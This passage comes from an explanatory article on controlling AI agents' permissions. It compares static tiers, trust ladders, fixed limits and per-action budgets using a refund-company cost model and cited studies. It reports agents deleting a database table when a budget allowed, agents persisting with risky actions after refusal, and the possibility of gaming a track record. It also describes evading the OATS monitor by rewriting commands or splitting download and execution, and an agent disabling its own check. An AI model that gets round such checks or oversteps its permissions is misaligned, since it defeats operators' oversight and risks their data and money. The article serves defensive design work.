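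Both decisions depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it, and neither requires a count of past mistakes. Zheng and colleagues expect levels to change, for example when the company gets better at undoing a system's work, but a person has to decide to change them.

Static tiers are predictable, so a team can plan its reviewers' hours around next month's permissions. They are also easy to audit, since an auditor only has to compare the agent's settings with an approved list. To check an agent's level on a ladder, the auditor would have to recalculate it from the log and check whether the log was complete. And because no promotion depends on the record, nobody can earn one by hiding an incident.

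The main drawback of static tiers is that careful and careless agents get the same permissions. An agent that gets worse also keeps its permissions unless somebody notices and changes its tier.

### How users widen access by themselves

Many static tiers change over time. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, and many gradually stopped approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% by 750 sessions. Some of this increase may come from users setting up the product to match preferences they already had, or from users who distrusted the agent leaving before their 750th session.

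Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to 9%. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns.

Some users widen permissions until the agent can run almost any command without asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users approved 97% of the actions that Claude Code asked about but rejected 39% of the plans it presented, so they seem to read some requests.

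This amounts to a permission ladder without demotion. A user who clicks "don't ask again" after a few good commands has promoted the agent on a very short record, and no later incident automatically reverses the promotion.

The user's skill also affects how much an agent does alone. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a prompt from a novice led to about five actions and a prompt from an expert to about 12. Among otherwise similar sessions, each step up a five-point scale of expertise increased the number of actions by about 9%, so most of the gap came from other differences, such as the kind of work. Still, an agent's clean record with an expert may not apply when a novice uses the agent.

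People might narrow access again after an agent makes a mistake, but the evidence is limited. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 200 people on which data an imaginary assistant could share with other software. In five of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

| | Only necessary data | Some unnecessary data |
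|---|---|---|
| Participants who never chose "always share" | 17.2% | 25.6% |
| Participants who never chose "never share" | 32.0% | 21.2% |

Participants were more cautious when the assistant asked for too much. The first row may exaggerate the effect, because fewer questions included unnecessary data, so participants had fewer chances to choose "always share". The second row is more convincing, since fewer chances would have raised that figure, not lowered it. But both rows measure reactions to the faulty request itself, not whether people would trust the assistant less the following week.

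People can also react only to mistakes they notice. Participants agreed to share data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the assistant needed it, and still agreed about 38% of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary. Wu and colleagues trained a model that predicted participants' choices with 85.1% accuracy. Such a model could spare users many prompts, but it would learn their tendency to share too much.

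### What each option costs

The refund company can compare its options by adding the cost of reviews to the cost of incidents. Suppose that:

- a review costs €1, so reviewing all of an agent's 200 weekly actions costs €200;
- reviewers catch every incident before it does harm, and a caught incident counts in the agent's record;
- only agents at level 4 work without review, and the company learns of their incidents afterwards.

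The average agent has 0.17 incidents a week. If each incident costs about €1,180 (€200 ÷ 0.17), reviewing every action and reviewing none both cost €200 per agent-week. Any fixed mixture of the two, such as reviewing every second action, costs the same.

On a ladder, the weekly cost for an agent is

200 × (1 − s) + s × λ × L

where s is the share of time it spends at level 4 in the long run, λ is its expected number of incidents a week and L is the cost of an incident. On the fast ladder, which drops an agent two levels after a bad week, a careful agent is at level 4 for 90% of the time and costs about €20 in reviews and €55 in incidents. A careless agent is there for 49% of the time and costs about €102 and €166. The average for the two is €172.

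| Option | Reviews | Incidents | Total per agent-week | Incident costs at which it beats both static tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | €200 | €0 | €200 | |
| Review nothing | €0 | €200 | €200 | |
| Fast ladder | €61 | €111 | €172 | €805 to €1,480 |
| Reset ladder | €129 | €32 | €161 | €905 to €2,590 |
| Refund ladder | €117 | €33 | €150 | €825 to €2,950 |
| Perfect knowledge of each agent's type | €100 | €31 | €131 | €695 to €3,850 |

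The last row shows the best result any method of sorting agents could achieve, with the company reviewing every action by careless agents and none by careful ones. The refund ladder, which requires four clean weeks for each promotion, achieves about 70% of that saving.

If the company could choose any of these options except perfect knowledge, the cheapest would depend on the cost of an incident:

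| Cost of an incident | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below €805 | Review nothing |
| €805 to €850 | Fast ladder |
| €850 to €2,950 | Refund ladder |
| Above €2,950 | Review everything |

The reset ladder, which sends an agent back to level 1 after any incident, is never the cheapest. Without the refund ladder, the reset ladder would be the best choice from about €1,020 to €2,590.

The company's own limits may be tighter than these ranges justify. If a mistaken refund costs only the amount paid, even a careless agent should be free to pay €200 without review, because review isn't worthwhile until an incident costs about €695. Tighter limits make sense if incidents cost more than the refund, or if the company doubts its estimated incident rates.

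The ranges shift upwards if reviewers miss incidents. If reviewers catch only half, and the company discovers the rest later, each review prevents half as much loss. Every incident cost in the two tables then doubles, and the refund ladder is the cheapest option when an incident costs between about €1,700 and €5,900.

The ladder's saving must also cover the cost of running it. At an incident cost of €1,180, the refund ladder saves €50 per agent-week. Auditing 5% of actions would take €10 of that if an audit cost as much as a review, and a careful audit would probably cost more.

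### When the ladder saves little or nothing

If all agents have the same incident rate, a ladder can't beat the better static tier, because its cost is a weighted average of the costs of reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. If the rates are close, a ladder can save only a little. With rates of 0.75 and 0.94 incidents per 1,000 actions, and an incident cost that again makes both static tiers cost €200, the refund ladder would cost about €199. Even knowing each agent's exact rate would only reduce the cost to €189.

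The ladder also loses its advantage when incidents are very expensive. If an incident costs €100,000, the refund ladder costs about €2,900 per agent-week, compared with €200 for reviewing everything. Even a careful agent working unreviewed would lose an average of €5,200 a week, so no track record would justify removing review.

The third problem is that the ladder takes time to reach the long-run average costs in the first table, because new agents start at level 1, where people review everything.

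| | First 13 weeks | First year | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast ladder | €178 | €174 | €172 |
| Reset ladder | €188 | €168 | €161 |
| Refund ladder | €197 | €165 | €150 |

If the vendor releases a new model every 13 weeks and the company discards the old record each time, the refund ladder saves only €3 per agent-week. The fast ladder does better despite promoting many careless agents.

Even with stable agents, there is a simpler alternative to a ladder. The company could review everything for 20 weeks and then assign each agent a permanent tier, with no further review for agents that had two incidents or fewer. About 91% of careful agents and 7% of careless ones would pass. Over the first year, including the trial, this would cost about €164 per agent-week, practically the same as the refund ladder. After that it would cost €142, €8 less than the ladder, because careful agents would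 no longer lose permissions after an unlucky week.

The ladder is therefore worth its extra complexity mainly when agents change. If an agent with a permanent pass became careless, it would cost €339 a week until somebody intervened. On the refund ladder, a careless agent costs about €208 a week in the long run. A company that expects few changes could run a one-time trial and repeat it after each update.

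### Permissions that no record unlocks

Individual incidents can cost far more or less than the €1,180 average. Suppose 99 incidents in 100 cost €180 and the other costs €100,000. The average is still about €1,180, so someone using the comparison above would still choose the refund ladder, at €150 per agent-week.

But suppose the company can tell in advance which actions could cause the €100,000 loss, and these are 5% of the total, or ten a week. Reviewing all ten, whatever the agent's record, costs €10 a week. Incidents from the other actions cost only €180 each, too little to justify review, and add about €30 a week. The total is about €40 a week, less than a third of what the company would pay if it knew each agent's type perfectly but treated all actions alike.

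Taneja and Weber build this distinction into their OATS software, which sorts actions into 33 classes and ranks them by severity. The 20 classes with a severity below 75 can eventually run without approval, but the other 13 always need it, however long an agent's clean record. Those 13 include running code straight from the internet, reading passwords, destructively deleting data, deploying software and changing who has access to a system. The program enforces this rule, so an operator can't switch it off in the settings.

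To see how often people would have to step in, Taneja and Weber asked an agent to install 53 skills whose documentation included at least one such action. The system held or blocked an action 170 times.

| Operator's policy | Interruptions | Per skill |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 170 | 3.2 |
| Let routine classes run unattended | 25 | 0.5 |
| Let every class run that can ever qualify | 25 | 0.5 |

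Letting routine classes run removes 145 interruptions, or 85%. All 145 were for ordinary system commands, so the most permissive policy gives the same result as the moderate one. The two would probably differ on a workload with more file changes or code merges. The other 25 interruptions remain under every policy. The agent attempted a permanently restricted action with 23 of the 53 skills, and the system stopped it each time.

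Taneja and Weber calculated the reduction from a log in which the system held these commands for review, so they did not observe what the agent would have done with more freedom. An operator could also get the 85% reduction without a ladder, by using a static tier that allows ordinary commands from the first day. A ladder gives the same reduction later, after the agent has shown that it handles those commands well. An operator has to decide whether that evidence is worth several hundred approvals.

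A mixture of fixed limits and a ladder seems the best design for most operators. At the refund company, it could look like this:

| Kind of action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Looking up an order, drafting a reply | Always allowed |
| Paying a refund of up to €1,000 | Depends on the agent's level |
| Exporting customer data, changing bank details | Always needs a person |

The record then matters only in the middle row, where incidents are serious enough to justify reviewing some actions but not all of them. Limiting the record's influence to that row reduces what anyone can gain by gaming it, and is a practical form of the ceiling that Zhang and Zhang recommend.

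Anthropic uses a similar mixture in Claude Code's automatic mode. Its classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants such an action has to leave the mode or run the command personally. The mode also has a short-term demotion, in which Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session.

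Fixed limits work only if the software recognises the restricted action. Taneja and Weber tested OATS by rewriting commands in eight ways that didn't change their effect. On average across the eight methods, it recognised 52% of the rewritten commands. It caught every command wrapped inside another, but none that downloaded a program in one step and ran it in a later one. An agent with access to the machine running the check could also disable it. The operator should therefore enforce the most important limits somewhere the agent can't reach, for instance by denying the agent's account permission to export customer data.

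### A budget for each action

A third option is Chen's Actuarial Action Interface, which deducts an amount from a limited budget for each risky action. The amount is an estimate of how much more loss the action could cause than a safer alternative, such as a draft for a person to approve, plus a safety margin. If the remaining budget is too small, the software carries out the safer alternative.

Three of Chen's seven action classes are free: reads, writes that only add data, and small payments. The other four have a price, and a larger payment costs more than a smaller one in the same class. The software doesn't return the money when an action turns out well, so an agent can run out of budget without causing any loss.

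Chen then measures how much authority the agent gets at each budget, giving more weight to more consequential actions, and calls the resulting curve the Authority Frontier. In a simulated refund department, Chen also tests a static tier, a fixed cap on each action.

| Rule | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap on each action | 75% | $287 |
| Budget of 200 | 40% | $42 |
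| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

A budget of 700 released slightly more authority than the fixed cap and caused about half the loss. This is promising for budgets, but the simulation had only five scenarios, and Chen chose the losses. A different cap might also have done better.

Chen also tested split payments. A $500 refund was too expensive for a budget of 500, but ten $50 coupons were free. Chen closed this gap by pricing the total paid to one customer:

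price = 1.5 × (total − 50), for totals above $50

The refund and the ten coupons now each count as 675 against the budget of 500, so the software refuses either. An agent can pay one customer at most about $383 within the period under this budget. The company would need a second budget to limit the total paid to all customers.

The right budget depends heavily on the work. Chen tested changes to a database, the simulated refund department, and recorded conversations from retail and airline customer service. Across these four environments, the budget needed to release half of the authority varied 22-fold.

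| Environment | Budget that releases half the authority | Average price of all the actions in a case | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 289 | 520 | 56% |
| Retail | 576 | 400 | 144% |
| Airline | 1,014 | 1,032 | 98% |
| Database | 6,457 | 9,602 | 67% |

Chen argues that the order reflects how hard it is to reverse the worst actions in each environment. Much of the spread comes from the prices, since deleting one database table costs about 6,400. Adjusting for the average price of a case, as in the last column, shrinks the spread from 22-fold to less than threefold. An operator can't copy a budget from one kind of work to another, and has to estimate the cost of its own worst actions first.

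Chen tested three models on a live database, and in all 30 runs a budget of 500 prevented all the losses that had occurred without the software. The table gives the average number of risky actions each model proposed after its first refusal.

| Model | Removing a table that only looked unused | Deleting old rows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.0 | 2.4 |

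The order reversed between the two tasks. With five runs per combination, some of the differences may be chance, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that is persistent on one task will be persistent on another. Chen's budget limited what the models could do but didn't make them equally safe. With a budget of 6,500, which was enough to delete the table, both GPT models deleted it in all five runs and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two.

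A budget works before the agent has any record, and it limits how much a careless agent can lose. Like static tiers, though, it doesn't distinguish careful agents from careless ones, since both get the same amount. Basing the size of the budget on the agent's record could correct this. Chen's planned work on experience rating would adjust the prices instead.

The refund company could try a simple version by tying its cap on unconfirmed refunds to the agent's level, for example €500 at level 2, €2,000 at level 3 and €10,000 at level 4. A careful agent could then do more work after each promotion, and if a level 4 agent suddenly became careless, the company would have at most €10,000 of its unconfirmed refunds at risk at any one time.
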